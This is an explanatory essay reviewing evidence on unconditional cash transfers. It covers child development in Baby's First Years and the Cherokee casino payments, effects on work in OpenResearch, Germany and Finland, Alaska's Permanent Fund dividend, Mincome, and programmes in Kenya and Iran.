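Two findings from biological measures point the other way. After one year of payments, babies in the higher-payment group showed some signs of more fast brain activity. When the children were four, Troller-Renfree, Costanzo and Duncan (2026), in *The impact of a monthly unconditional cash transfer on child brain activity*, found more activity only in the alpha frequency band, which was not the main test they had chosen in advance. In September 2026 the team also reported on chemical marks on the children's DNA that help regulate genes and that researchers use to estimate how fast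 a body is ageing. Children in the higher-payment group seemed to be ageing slightly more slowly, but their mothers showed no difference, according to *Cash transfers to mothers with low income may slow biological aging* from DUPRI, Duke University's population research institute. Random assignment makes the cash a credible cause, but the effect is small and nobody knows whether it will last or affect the children's health.

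The Baby's First Years researchers will continue to follow the children, and their *Statistical Analysis Plans for Phase 1 and Phase 2* (2026) cover data from ages six and eight. As of mid-2026, the team's list of papers, *Publications, by date of publication*, included none on child development at age six.

### Are the American results disappointing?

In August 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper, long a supporter of cash aid, wrote that giving people money had helped less than she had hoped. *It's Not Surprising That No-Strings-Attached Cash Didn't Help Kids*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, went further, concluding from Baby's First Years that a national child allowance would not improve children's development. A second article, *Free Cash to Poor Families Isn't Helping the Kids*, used the result to question pilots in Illinois and Washington, D.C., that give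 cash to mothers involved with the child welfare system. That goes beyond the evidence, because those pilots aim to prevent abuse and neglect, and the study's tests at age four measured skills and behaviour. Baby's First Years is collecting child protection records, which could provide more direct evidence.

Supporters of cash aid made several replies, some stronger than others. In HeraldNet's *Cash grants do help children and families in poverty*, they stressed that the study was still under way and that the pandemic or measurement errors might have hidden an effect. The campaigner Scott Santens, in *The New York Times Missed the Real Story on UBI and Kids*, called the age-four tests a few early proxies for what matters and preferred the long-run evidence, much of which comes from the Cherokee study. CLASP (2025), an anti-poverty group, also expects that benefits may appear once the children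 are at school. This claim has the merit of being testable, but each further round that finds no difference will make it harder to believe.

CLASP also argues that success should include gains that vocabulary tests don't measure, such as a mother being able to say yes to her child more often or buy a birthday cake. Miller and colleagues similarly note that recipients consumed more food, housing and leisure, which they evidently valued, even though their health did not improve. I don't think either point rebuts Piper, because the hope she gave up was that modest sums would also improve health and development.

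In *Right on Time* (2026), the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income, draws a narrower lesson from more than 250 American pilots, about how cash helps families through life's transitions. These presumably include the birth of a child, after which the larger payments changed what mothers bought and how they spent time with their babies but did not ease their stress. The sceptics have good evidence about the outcomes these trials measured over three or four years. They have less support when they generalise to permanent payments or to older children, and the casino study is the main reason for caution.

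### Why did Cherokee children gain?

The Cherokee payments differed from the two American trials in several ways at once.

| | Cherokee casino payments | Baby's First Years | OpenResearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra money per household per year | About $3,500 at first | About $3,760 | $11,400 |
| Share of earlier income | About 15% | About 18% | About 40% |
| Children's age at the start | 12 to about 17 | Newborn | Mixed |
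| End date that families expected | None | After 40 months, later 76 | After 3 years |
| Other recipients nearby | Almost the whole tribe | Few | Few |
| Children's behaviour | Fewer symptoms | No detectable change at four | No gain; parents reported more difficulties |

The size of the payments explains little of the difference in results. As a share of income, the first Cherokee payments were about the same size as those in Baby's First Years. Adjusted for inflation, $3,500 in the late 1990s was worth perhaps $5,500 in 2020, and OpenResearch paid twice that. Noble and colleagues say their payments were as large as the tax credits and welfare supplements that raised school achievement in earlier studies.

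The OpenResearch results also cast doubt on the idea that closer parenting explains the Cherokee results. Parents who received $1,000 a month supervised their children more closely too, and spent more on them. Yet they reported more developmental difficulties and stress in their children than control parents did, perhaps because they noticed more. School records showed little change, and Miller and colleagues found no effect on the children's health either. Closer supervision may be part of how money helps, but it evidently doesn't guarantee better outcomes.

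The trials clearly could have stopped too early to show effects on schooling, arrests and anxiety in adulthood, since four-year-olds are too young for these to be measured. This explanation is weaker for behaviour, because Cherokee children had begun to improve by the first interviews after the payments started. Baby's First Years had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, and the Cherokee effects were 0.23 for behavioural symptoms and 0.37 for emotional ones. If the payments had helped four-year-olds as much, the trial would probably have shown it.

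Age is a more plausible explanation. The Cherokee money arrived just as children reached the years when delinquency, drinking and leaving school begin, so a calmer home could prevent more trouble. Noble's team notes that most earlier American studies with good results were also of school-aged children or adolescents. But those programmes were not pure cash, since one tied its payments to parents' work and another's benefits could only be spent on food. The wider literature has the same problem. *Costs of child poverty*, a UK government review, found 13 studies of income and school readiness, but the programmes they covered included earnings supplements and payments that depended on medical check-ups. OpenResearch's families had children of various ages, so their school records are some evidence against the age explanation, but comparing teenagers alone would be a fairer test.

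Whether payments were permanent may help explain why some benefits grew and others faded. Among Cherokee children, whose families received permanent payments, the effect on behaviour grew from one round of interviews to the next. The benefits for adults in OpenResearch's temporary programme faded after a year. A family that expects the money to continue can move house or cut back a second job without planning to reverse the decision. Mothers in Baby's First Years learned of each extension only when it was made, which may have made such decisions harder. But no large trial in a rich country has randomly assigned some families to temporary payments and others to permanent ones, so the pattern may be a coincidence.

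Swedish lottery prizes are the closest test, because parents could keep the winnings and spread them over many years. A 2016 study by Cesarini, Lindqvist, Östling and Björn Wallace used national records to compare the children of players who won larger and smaller prizes. A prize of a million kronor, well over $100,000, made almost no difference to children's school performance, skills or use of prescription drugs. The children went to hospital somewhat more in the years after the win and may have been less likely to become obese. These results count against the view that lasting wealth is enough, and they weaken the arguments based on the amount of money and the length of follow-up. But Sweden already provides free schooling and nearly free health care, and most winners were not poor. Cherokee children whose families had been poor gained the most schooling, so the Swedish result may have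 little bearing on them.

Another possibility is that the money worked because the whole tribe received it. A Cherokee teenager's friends and cousins had families who were also better off, whereas a trial participant in Chicago or Omaha might not know any other recipients. If this mattered much, children living among other tribal members should have gained more than those living elsewhere. Children off the reservation seem to have gained about as much, which is modest evidence against this explanation, though many of them probably had Cherokee relatives and friends nearby.

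The pandemic probably reduced the effect of Baby's First Years somewhat. Mothers in the study were eligible for about $15,000 in government payments and tax credits in 2021, roughly double the previous year's amount, so an extra $313 a month added less than it would have in ordinary times. Inflation then cut the money's purchasing power by about 18% over the study. But the cash led mothers to devote about the same amount of extra time and money to their children before, during and after the worst of the pandemic, and it had no effect on development in any of those periods. If government aid had hidden the benefits of cash, recipients in the OpenResearch trial should have gained least in the first year, when that aid was highest, but they gained most then.

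The Cherokee estimates may also be too high, because the payments were not assigned at random. The newer trials have stronger designs and larger samples, and their results are a reason to lower estimates of what the casino money did by itself, particularly for the very large differences at ages 25 and 30. They are a weaker reason to doubt the gains in adolescence, because no trial has yet paid the families of poor teenagers an income they expected to keep.

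## How much less do people work when they receive cash?

People who received OpenResearch's $1,000 a month did less paid work than the control group. In their January 2026 revision, Vivalt and colleagues estimate that the payments reduced the share of people in work by 4.1 percentage points, recipients' work by about 1.3 hours a week, and income from other sources by about $1,800 a year. Adding partners' hours brings the average fall to about 2.5 hours a week. Only a third of participants lived with a partner at the start, so those partners probably cut back by more than three hours a week each. The researchers had not planned the test of partners' hours in advance, so its result needs some caution.

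Vivalt and colleagues estimated in July 2024 that the payments reduced employment by 2.0 percentage points, and by September 2025 they had raised the estimate to 3.9. The estimate depends on the data source. In the surveys, recipients were 2.3 points less likely to be employed. In the records that employers file with the states for unemployment insurance, the gap was 6.6 points. The researchers' preferred estimate of 4.1 points uses those records where they could match them, and survey answers for people who did not consent to share theirs.

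The records miss a good deal of freelance and gig work, so someone who swapped a payroll job for delivery driving would seem to have stopped working. The researchers looked for such switches and found no sign of them. Surveys rely on people to remember and report their work correctly. The margin of error is more than three points either way, so the true fall could be anywhere from about 1 point to 7.

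The gap in state records also widened over time, from 3.7 points after a year and a half to 7.0 points in the eleventh of the twelve quarters, according to Pathways to Work, a US government review of employment research. The review gives the study its highest quality rating. Recipients took more steps to find work in the final year. After the payments ended, the gap was smaller and no longer distinguishable from zero.

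### What was left of the money

Dividing the fall in other income by the extra $11,400 a year shows how much of each dollar went on working less.

| | Participant alone | Whole household |
|---|---|---|
| Extra payment per year | $11,400 | $11,400 |
| Fall in other income | About $1,800 | About $3,200 |
| Fall per dollar received | 16 cents | 28 cents |
| Left as extra income | About $9,600 (84%) | About $8,200 (72%) |

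The September 2025 version reports that household income fell by 29 cents per dollar received, or about $3,300. This estimate is less certain than the one for participants' own income because it relies on a single total that participants gave for everyone's income. Those totals showed a fall of $4,300, or 38 cents per dollar. Participants' single totals for their own income had overstated the fall compared with more careful measures, so the researchers scaled the household figure down in the same proportion.

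Either way, most of the payment remained as extra income.

### Who stopped working, and what they did instead

Most of the average fall of 1.3 hours a week came from people who were out of work when they would otherwise have had a job, rather than from workers slightly shortening their weeks. People in the control group who had jobs worked about 41 hours a week, so the 2.3-point fall in employment found by the survey would by itself lower the average by 0.9 hours. The people out of work had generally left their main job rather than a second or third one. Low-paid jobs often come with fixed hours, and at the start of the trial 44% of the employed participants said they would rather work more or fewer hours.

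The researchers asked participants to record a full weekday and a full weekend day in a phone app, in 15-minute blocks, to see how they used the time they no longer spent working. Leisure rose most. The results rule out even small increases in time spent on child care, exercise, job hunting or self-improvement. Participants also recorded whom they were with, and the only change that stood out was that they spent less time with their boss.

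Recipients stayed out of work about 0.8 months longer than the average spell of 7.8 months. They were more likely to apply for a job but sent about 0.8 fewer applications every three months than the control group, which sent 5.5. Both groups applied for similar jobs, which suggests that recipients searched less hard rather than more selectively. The researchers asked about 35 aspects of job quality, from benefits to shifts cancelled at short notice, and found no improvement, although advocates of cash often hope that it will let people hold out for a better job. Recipients earned 13 cents less an hour, and the data rule out a gain of more than 58 cents.

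Overall there was no detectable increase in new businesses, but the estimate grew each year and a rise of up to 2.5 points is consistent with the data. The businesses were small; one participant bought a vending machine for an apartment block. Recipients did not earn significantly more degrees either. Those in their twenties seem to have studied somewhat more, though this difference could be due to chance. They also cut their work the most, so education may explain part of the fall in work in that group.

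The poorest participants did not cut back most. Those whose households had been above the poverty line reduced their earnings by more.

### Thirty trials and two opposite readings

Corinth and Mayhew compared 30 randomised American trials and found that cash raised employment by an average of 0.8 percentage points. In the four trials with at least 500 recipients, it lowered employment by an average of 3.2 points. Employment fell by 4 points in Los Angeles, 5 in Compton, California, and 4.1 in OpenResearch's trial, but rose by 0.2 in Chelsea, Massachusetts, where payments lasted only nine months.

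Small trials give more scattered results, but small size alone does not bias them up or down. The 26 smaller trials average a rise of about 1.4 points, and they differ so much that chance could easily move that average by 3 points in either direction. Attrition can bias all the results in the same direction. If employed people in the control group are too busy to answer a survey that brings them little, cash will seem to have raised employment. Recipients have more reason to stay in touch, so this could have happened in several trials, but nobody has shown that it did. The Los Angeles trial lost more than half its sample and still found a fall in employment.

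The contrast also depends on the cutoff Corinth and Mayhew chose for the number of recipients. Three other trials had 400 or 402 recipients, and one of them, in Denver, reported a 20-point rise. Including these three changes the average from a fall of 3.2 points to a rise of 0.9. Weighting all 30 trials by number of recipients gives an average fall of 0.4 points. Pooling these trials therefore settles little, and the better reason to expect a moderate fall is that OpenResearch found one in a study with a large sample, little attrition and state records.

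Its result also fits earlier research. To compare payments of different sizes, economists calculate an income elasticity, which is the percentage change in employment divided by the percentage change in income. At the start, 58% of participants had jobs, so a fall of 4.1 percentage points is a drop of about 7%. The payments raised household income by about 40%, which gives an elasticity of −0.18, meaning that 10% more income goes with about 1.8% fewer people in work. Corinth and Mayhew compare this with a 2019 report on child poverty by the US National Academies, which used values between 0 and −0.12, and a study of the 2021 child tax credit that found −0.34 among parents of young children.

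Both authors work at the American Enterprise Institute, which calls itself nonpartisan but favours free markets. Their paper lists every trial's result, so anyone can redo the averages. They warn against using the trials to predict the effects of a permanent national programme.

Campaigners interpret similar evidence in the opposite way. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) draws on more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash strengthens employment. Several of its most striking figures compare recipients only with themselves at an earlier date. In Seattle, employment rose from 37% to 66% during the pilot. Such comparisons can mislead. In OpenResearch's trial, about 58% of recipients had jobs when they enrolled, mostly before or early in the pandemic, and about 72% did during the payments. But employment in the control group also rose, from about 59% to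 74%. Without a control group, the trial would have seemed to show that cash helped 14 people in every hundred into work.

The memo also argues that people who cut their hours usually drop a second job to spend time with their families. It cites single parents in OpenResearch's trial, who were 18% less likely to work two jobs. The explanation may be right for single parents, but it doesn't fit the trial's participants as a whole, and the memo leaves out the fall in employment.

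### Lottery winners

Lottery prizes are better evidence than a three-year trial of how people respond to a lasting increase in income, because the trial's payments stop. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, used tax records of American winners to estimate that each extra dollar of unearned income in a year reduces a household's earnings by about 50 cents. The household also pays about 10 cents less in tax on its earnings, so it can spend 60 cents more.

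That is nearly twice the response in OpenResearch's trial. Part of the reason may be that lottery players have higher incomes on average than OpenResearch's participants, and in both studies better-off households cut back more. The lottery estimate also depends on how researchers convert a lump sum into yearly income, usually by assuming that winners spread the money over their lives. If winners spend it faster, their yearly income from the prize is larger than assumed, and the response per dollar is smaller. OpenResearch's recipients did not spread the money over their lives. If they had, they would have saved about 90% of it and spent only $95 a month more than the control group.

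Swedish lottery winners responded less. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) found that winners' earnings fell modestly as soon as they won and stayed lower. The fall was similar for men and women and across ages and education levels. The paper's model implies that someone who wins at 20 gives up about 17 cents of lifetime earnings per dollar won, while someone who wins at 60, with few working years left, gives up about 4 cents. These are lifetime totals, so they can't be compared directly with the yearly American figure. Unlike OpenResearch's couples, the winners cut back more than their spouses did.

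The Swedish results are most relevant to permanent payments because the fall in earnings persisted. They don't suggest that people take a short break and then go back to working as before.

### The negative income tax experiments

The US government ran four randomised experiments with a negative income tax between 1968 and about 1980. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021), a study of the Finnish trial, reports that participants worked less and that women reduced their work more than men did. These experiments are a poor guide to the effects of an unconditional payment because their benefits shrank as people earned more, which gave recipients a reason to work less beyond the extra income itself.

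The experiments also had serious flaws. Vivalt and her colleagues list errors in the random assignment, uneven attrition and systematic misreporting of income. The misreporting probably exaggerated the effect on work, since participants who hid earnings received larger payments and appeared to work less. OpenResearch's recipients had no such reason to hide earnings, because their payments did not depend on what they earned.

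### Germany and Finland

In the German pilot, recipients were about as likely to be employed as the comparison group. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, checked this in social security records as well as surveys. The difference in employment was 0.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points, which is too wide to rule out a fall as large as the American one.

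The two trials' results match more closely on hours. German recipients' weekly hours fell by about 1.3 relative to the comparison group's, the same as in OpenResearch's trial, although with so few recipients the difference could be due to chance. The broadcaster DW reported that recipients still worked 40 hours a week on average, and treated this as proof that basic income does not make people lazy. Both figures are accurate, because recipients' hours rose from 37.8 to about 39.3 during the trial, while the comparison group's rose from 37.3 to about 40.1.

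The share of recipients in full-time jobs fell by about 5 percentage points relative to the comparison group, and the share in part-time work rose by 3, but both changes could be due to chance. Recipients also applied for fewer jobs, and they were no more likely to change employer, although the researchers had expected them to be. No participant had been unemployed for more than a year when they joined, so they may have been more attached to their jobs than low-income Americans were.

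Finland's trial tested something different, because its payment left people without a job no richer but let them keep more of their wages if they found work. Verho and his co-authors calculated that a person on ordinary benefits who took a job at €2,000 a month lost 65.5% of the wage to taxes and reduced benefits, and so gained about €690. Recipients of the basic income lost 42.5% and gained about €1,150.

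An extra €460 a month had little effect on how much recipients worked. In the first year, they worked 1.5 days more than the comparison group's average of 49, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second year they worked 6.6 days more, but the government had tightened the rules for unemployment benefits that January, and the change affected the comparison group more. Most recipients of the minimum benefit probably faced obstacles that money could not remove. Many had been out of work for a long time, and a third had only a basic education. Recipients could ignore the employment office but kept attending its programmes at a high rate, perhaps because participants received a supplement.

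The Finnish trial therefore provides little evidence about how much extra income reduces work. It shows that removing the duty to look for a job did not lead unemployed people to work less over two years.

### Is working less a cost?

Vivalt and colleagues conclude that recipients' choices show that time away from work is "something they prize highly." A household that gave up $3,200 of income could have kept earning it and still received the payments, so the free time must have been worth at least that much to the people who took it. On this view, a dollar of cash is worth a full dollar to recipients, however they divide it between spending and leisure.

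When recipients earn less, they pay less tax, so the government loses some revenue. For OpenResearch's participants, the loss was about 4 cents per dollar paid out, which means each dollar of benefit cost the government about $1.04. In the German study, the estimated loss was roughly 7.5% of the payment, with a wide margin of error. Neither figure includes the effect of the higher taxes that a large programme would need.

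This calculation omits the effects on employers, who lose workers, and on customers, who lose what those workers would have produced. A person who spends two years out of a job may also earn less afterwards, and someone who leaves work at 25 may not foresee that.

Recipients may have gained less from the time off than their choices imply. The gains in wellbeing faded after the first year, while the gap in work kept growing. If free time made people lastingly happier, the improvement should have grown too. But people may value time with friends or an afternoon's rest without rating their lives more highly in surveys. Some recipients may also have stopped working for health reasons. Recipients were 4.2 percentage points more likely than the control group to report a condition that limited the work they could do, although that difference was no longer significant by the last survey.

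In Germany the benefit seems to have come from having the option to leave a job, since few people used it. Susann Fiedler, who helped lead the trial, says in WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026) that even having this option changes how people experience their job. Recipients reported less stress and a stronger bargaining position at work, but this did not bring them better terms from employers. They said they would need about the same pay as the comparison group to take a new job, and would accept about the same pay cut before quitting.

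Whether working less harms recipients depends partly on what happens to their careers after the payments end. So far, the records show the gap narrowing. Nearly nine in ten of OpenResearch's participants have agreed to share their administrative records, and the researchers asked for permission to follow them for 30 years.

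## What happens to work when everyone in a place is paid?

Trials that pay a few people in each place cannot show economy-wide effects, but Alaska pays most of its population at once. In 2024 it paid $1.06 billion to 624,489 people, about 84% of its residents, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. Spending on that scale could create jobs, which might offset some of the work that people give up when they have more money.

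### How Alaska funds and sets the dividend

Alaska's voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976, worried that legislators had quickly spent an oil windfall of nearly $900 million. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties go into the fund's principal, which the state may invest but not spend, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Understanding the Fund*. Realised investment profits go into a separate reserve, which the legislature can spend. The first plan for sharing them would have given each adult $50 for every year they had lived in Alaska since statehood in 1959. The US Supreme Court struck that plan down in 1982, and the legislature instead paid everyone $1,000, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*. Children receive the same amount as adults. New arrivals must wait a year to qualify, and people in prison for a felony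 are ineligible.

Under the state law in Justia's *2018 Alaska Statutes* (2018), 21% of the fund's net income over the last five years is available for distribution, and half of that goes to dividends in equal shares. The fund's realised income was recently about $25 billion over five years, so this formula would give roughly $4,200 a person before deductions. The state stopped following it in 2016, when the governor vetoed half of the payment. Since 2018 the law has also limited the state's annual withdrawals from the fund. The limit is now 5% of the fund's average value over five years, or about $4.0 billion for the 2027 financial year. The 2025 dividend used about a sixth of that year's withdrawal.

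| Year | Payment per person | People paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | 470,897 | $0.47 billion |
| 1984 | $331 | 482,135 | $0.16 billion |
| 2000 | $1,964 | 583,633 | $1.15 billion |
| 2015 | $2,072 | 641,561 | $1.33 billion |
| 2020 | $992 | 630,937 | $0.63 billion |
| 2022 | $3,284 | 625,912 | $2.06 billion |
| 2023 | $1,312 | 624,354 | $0.82 billion |
| 2024 | $1,702 | 624,489 | $1.06 billion |
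| 2025 | $1,000 | More than 600,000 | About $0.6 billion |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Nearly 600,000 | About $0.7 billion |

The figures for 2022, 2024 and 2026 include one-off energy payments. The number of recipients in 2026 comes from the governor's office, as reported in *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

The fund that pays Alaska's dividend depends much less on oil than it once did. New oil revenue fell from 12.2% of the fund's value in 1982 to 0.6% in 2016, and the rest of its growth comes from investments around the world. For most of the dividend's history, then, a large payment did not mean Alaska's own economy was doing well, which makes the dividend's effects easier to study.

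### Building a second Alaska

*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) used synthetic control to estimate the effect of Alaska's dividend on employment. The data came from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households, from 1977 to 2014. Separate figures for Alaska start only in 1977, so the study had five years of data from before the first payment.

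Their procedure chose the mix of other states that most resembled Alaska in those five years, judged by average employment and by the population's age, sex, education and industries. No state's weight can be negative and the weights must add up to 100%, so the result is always an average of real places. In an online appendix, Jones and Marinescu (2021) list the mix they used for employment:

synthetic Alaska = 42.8% Utah + 34.2% Wyoming + 9.2% Washington + 7.9% Nevada + 3.4% Montana + 2.5% Minnesota

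Before 1982, an average of 63.9% of people aged 16 or over had jobs in both the real and the synthetic Alaska, and in a typical year the two differed by about half a percentage point. They matched less closely in other respects, such as age. About 69% of people in the real Alaska were of prime working age, 25 to 64, compared with 64% in the synthetic one.

From 1982 to 2014, Alaska's employment rate averaged 0.1 percentage points higher than that of synthetic Alaska, a weighted average of other states. Jones and Marinescu ran placebo tests, repeating the procedure for all 50 states and the District of Columbia as if a dividend had begun in each year from 1978 to 2013. About 94% of the 1,836 placebo gaps were larger than Alaska's.

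Part-time work did increase. After the dividend began, the share of all Alaskans in part-time jobs was 1.8 percentage points (17%) higher than in the synthetic state, and only 2% of the placebo gaps were as large. The synthetic state for this outcome was a different mix, 73% Nevada, which again tracked Alaska closely before 1982. Much of the increase came from married women, whose part-time rate rose by 3.5 points, while the rise among men was too small to distinguish from chance. If total employment stayed the same, some people probably moved from full-time to part-time jobs.

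The finding on part-time work is less robust than the one on employment. When Jones and Marinescu used the same mix of states for both outcomes, or chose states that also resembled Alaska in oil production, the rise in part-time work shrank to about 1 point and was no longer statistically significant. The rise also falls just short of significance when Alaska is compared only with other states in 1982, leaving out the placebo years. Employment stayed level or rose by 2 or 3 points in most of the alternative versions. But the main employment estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3.

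### Did the spending create jobs?

Jones and Marinescu had expected employment to fall. In the Swedish lottery study by Cesarini and colleagues, a prize of $140,000 reduced employment by about 2 percentage points. The average Alaskan household receives about $3,960 a year from the dividend. Over a lifetime of 79 years, at 3% interest, these payments are worth about $119,000 today, so the lottery result implies that the dividend should reduce employment by about 1.7 percentage points.

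They then estimated how many jobs the spending should create. They assumed that people spend half of the dividend, that 69% of this spending stays in Alaska, and that every $100,000 spent there supports 1.9 jobs. With an average dividend of $1,495 a person, the rise in the share of people with jobs is

0.5 × 0.69 × 1.9 × $1,495 ÷ $100,000 ≈ 0.010

or 1.0 percentage point. A second method, based on how local employment responds to changes in wealth, gives the same answer. Together the two forces should reduce employment by 0.7 points. The actual estimate was slightly above zero, so Jones and Marinescu conclude that individuals cut back a little while the extra local spending created enough jobs to hide it.

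The explanation is reasonable, but synthetic control cannot test it directly. The method produces one estimate for the whole state, which would be the same whether two large effects cancelled out or both were close to zero. The margin of error of about 3 points also covers every candidate, including a fall of 1.7 points with no new jobs. The calculation behind that 1.7 assumes people spend half the dividend, which is double another economist's estimate of a quarter, though that estimate left out durable goods such as cars. It also assumes 79 years of future dividends, but a 40-year-old has about 39 left. Using 39 years cuts the expected fall to about 1.3 points, which leaves less for new jobs to offset.

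Jones and Marinescu looked for indirect evidence by splitting the economy in two. Extra local spending should help restaurants, shops and builders, whose customers are nearby, but not industries that sell mainly to the rest of the world. Employment barely changed in the sectors that sell locally and fell by 4.8 points in those that trade widely, which fits their explanation. However, for both groups, the comparison states matched Alaska worse than in almost any of the placebo cases. For the trading sectors, synthetic Alaska was 99% Oregon, and before 1982 it typically missed the real figure by 6 points, more than the estimated effect. They call the result only suggestive, and it deserves very little weight.

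A simpler explanation is that the dividend is too small to affect whether people work. It has usually been worth 2% to 6% of Alaskans' personal income, while OpenResearch's payments were worth 40% of recipients' household income. Jones and Marinescu reply that the dividend's lifetime value is much larger than most of the Swedish lottery prizes, and that winners' responses grew roughly in proportion to the prize. Some effect is therefore likely, but an effect of about one percentage point would be hard to detect in a single state.

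### Reasons for doubt

The Trans-Alaska Pipeline was finished in 1977, and the oil money led the state to abolish its income tax in 1980, two years before the first dividend. Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer (2023) argue in *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes* that this timing makes it hard to attribute long-run changes to the dividend. Lower taxes could have encouraged people to work and so hidden a fall in work caused by the dividend. Jones and Marinescu tested for this by treating 1980 as the starting year and found no change in employment, but they had only two years of data for that test. Adjusting for the many people who moved to Alaska during the boom made little difference to the employment result.

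If Alaska had not paid dividends, it might have spent more on schools, and teachers spend their wages locally too. Jones and Marinescu estimate that education's share of government spending fell by 7.4 percentage points relative to synthetic Alaska, which was again a poor match.

Two other studies use differences in the size of the dividend instead of comparing Alaska with other states. The economists Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn found that people worked less when their families received more. Their estimates imply that a 10% rise in income from sources other than work reduces work by about 1%. Because they compare Alaskans with one another, their result leaves out any boost to the whole state's economy, so it could be right even if total employment did not fall. Bibler and his co-authors object that the estimate depends on family size, since larger families get more dividends, and people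 with more children may work different hours for other reasons.

Most Alaskans receive the money in early October, so Bibler's team instead checked whether work changed more in the following months in years when the dividend was large. They studied adults aged 20 to 55 between 1994 and 2017. Other states would be a poor month-to-month comparison because Alaska has about 15% more jobs in July and August than in January, while the average difference elsewhere is under 5%.

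For each extra $1,000 in the dividend, the share of men with jobs rose by 1.7 percentage points, and the effect faded by January. Employed women worked about 1.3 hours less a week until February, and those with children aged five or younger cut back by more than two hours. In the same test on every other state, none showed as large a fall in women's hours or rise in men's employment. The rise among men is better evidence that the dividend creates jobs than anything in the synthetic control study, since more cash alone gives men little reason to work more. It is not conclusive, because the money might also help some people pay the costs of getting to work.

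When the dividend was $1,000 larger, total hours of work fell by 1.9% in the months after the payment, or about 0.8% over a year. A 2019 draft by Bibler and colleagues put the yearly fall at 0.2%. These figures measure the short-run effect of a bigger dividend. They are based only on changes in work around the payment date, so they leave out the effect on an Alaskan who works part-time all year because she knows the money will come every October.

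In a 2017 survey of Alaskans, 55% said the dividend made no difference to their willingness to work, 21% said it had a positive effect and 16% said it had a negative one.

### Dauphin

Paying a whole town does not always reduce the effect on work. In the mid-1970s, the Canadian and Manitoba governments' Mincome experiment offered everyone in Dauphin, a farming town of about 10,000 people, a guaranteed income for three years. It was a negative income tax, with payments reduced by about 50 cents for each dollar of other income. The governments ran out of money and interest before anyone analysed most of the Dauphin data. Decades later, the economist Evelyn Forget found from health records that hospital admissions in Dauphin had fallen by 8.5% relative to those of similar Manitobans elsewhere.

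The sociologists David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner used the old surveys to estimate that labour market participation fell by about 11 percentage points in Dauphin. They attribute nearly a third of this to the whole community being eligible. Leaving a job may be easier when friends and neighbours are also working less, and people face less pressure to find work in a town that accepts this. If Calnitsky and Latner are right, social norms can counteract the effect of local spending on employment. Their evidence comes from a single town, and part of the fall probably comes from the substitution effect. But the Alaskan studies don't rule out a similar effect from a payment large enough to live on.

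### Kenya and Iran

Since 2018 the charity GiveDirectly has run a trial in Kenya that covers whole villages. Researchers randomly assigned 295 villages to four groups. Every adult in 44 villages was to receive about $0.75 a day for 12 years. Adults in 80 villages received the same amount for two years, adults in 71 received about $500 at once, and adults in the other 100 received nothing. Comparing whole villages lets researchers measure economy-wide effects as well as individual ones.

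In 2023, Abhijit Banerjee and his colleagues published results from about two years after the payments began. People in the paid villages worked no less overall, but they moved from wage work into businesses of their own. Shops and other businesses outside farming grew most. By then, villages with 12-year and two-year payments had received the same amount of money, but business grew more in those expecting another ten years of payments. Many people there had joined savings clubs whose members take turns receiving the whole pot, and people can join with more confidence when their payments will continue. This suggests that a short trial can understate the effects of a lasting income.

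An earlier Kenyan experiment by Dennis Egger and colleagues gave poorer households one-off payments that added up to about 15% of the local economy. Each dollar raised local output by about $2.60 with no fall in employment, according to Jones and Marinescu. Prices barely rose. Local firms could sell more without many more workers or machines, which is less likely in a place with full employment. The money also came from foreign donors, so no local taxes offset the extra spending.

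Iran funded its transfers domestically. In late 2010 the government sharply raised the subsidised prices of fuel and bread and began paying almost every citizen the same monthly sum in compensation, at first worth more than a quarter of the median income. Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei used surveys that followed the same households and found no overall fall in employment or hours, although critics had expected people to stop working. Women and self-employed men seem to have worked slightly more. But they compared Iranians who received different amounts relative to their incomes, so their study, like Feinberg and Kuehn's, could not measure effects on the whole economy. Many families also gained less than the full payment because fuel and bread cost more, and inflation soon eroded the remaining gain.

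### Why poor countries may differ

The results from Kenya and Iran are typical of poorer countries. *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) combines 115 studies of 72 programmes in low- and middle-income countries. It uses Bayesian meta-analysis, which estimates the average effect and how much the true effect varies between programmes. This method moves imprecise results towards the average, so a small study with a dramatic finding has limited influence. Ten of the thirteen outcomes improved, including income, food consumption, savings and other assets, school enrolment and children's height. Labour supply and psychological wellbeing also rose. Most programmes of this kind pay selected poor households, so the analysis is better evidence about recipients than about whole economies.

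In the United States, OpenResearch found neither a rise in work nor a lasting gain in wellbeing. One likely reason for the contrast with poor countries is that a farmer or street trader there often lacks the money to buy stock, animals or tools, so cash makes her work more productive. Most OpenResearch recipients with jobs worked for an employer, who provides the equipment. A person who has been going hungry may also be able to work more once she can eat properly. The income effect is probably weaker among the very poor, for whom another meal or a better roof is worth more than an extra hour of rest.

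## Does self-government drive tribal development?

Unlike Alaskans and Kenyan villagers, who received money but no new powers to govern themselves, American Indian tribes gained both within about 15 years. In 1975 Congress began to give them control of their own public services, and in 1988 it passed a law that let many of them open casinos. Incomes on reservations then rose quickly, and researchers disagree about how much of the increase came from the money and how much from self-government.

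### From federal control to self-determination

The United States made treaties with tribes as nations until 1871. For about a century afterwards, federal agencies ran most reservations. The General Allotment Act of 1887 split commonly held tribal land into private plots, and many owners soon lost theirs to speculators and farmers. By the mid-1920s, non-Indians controlled about two thirds of what had been tribal land (Akee, Jones and Simeonova 2025, *Place Based Economic Development and Tribal Casinos*).

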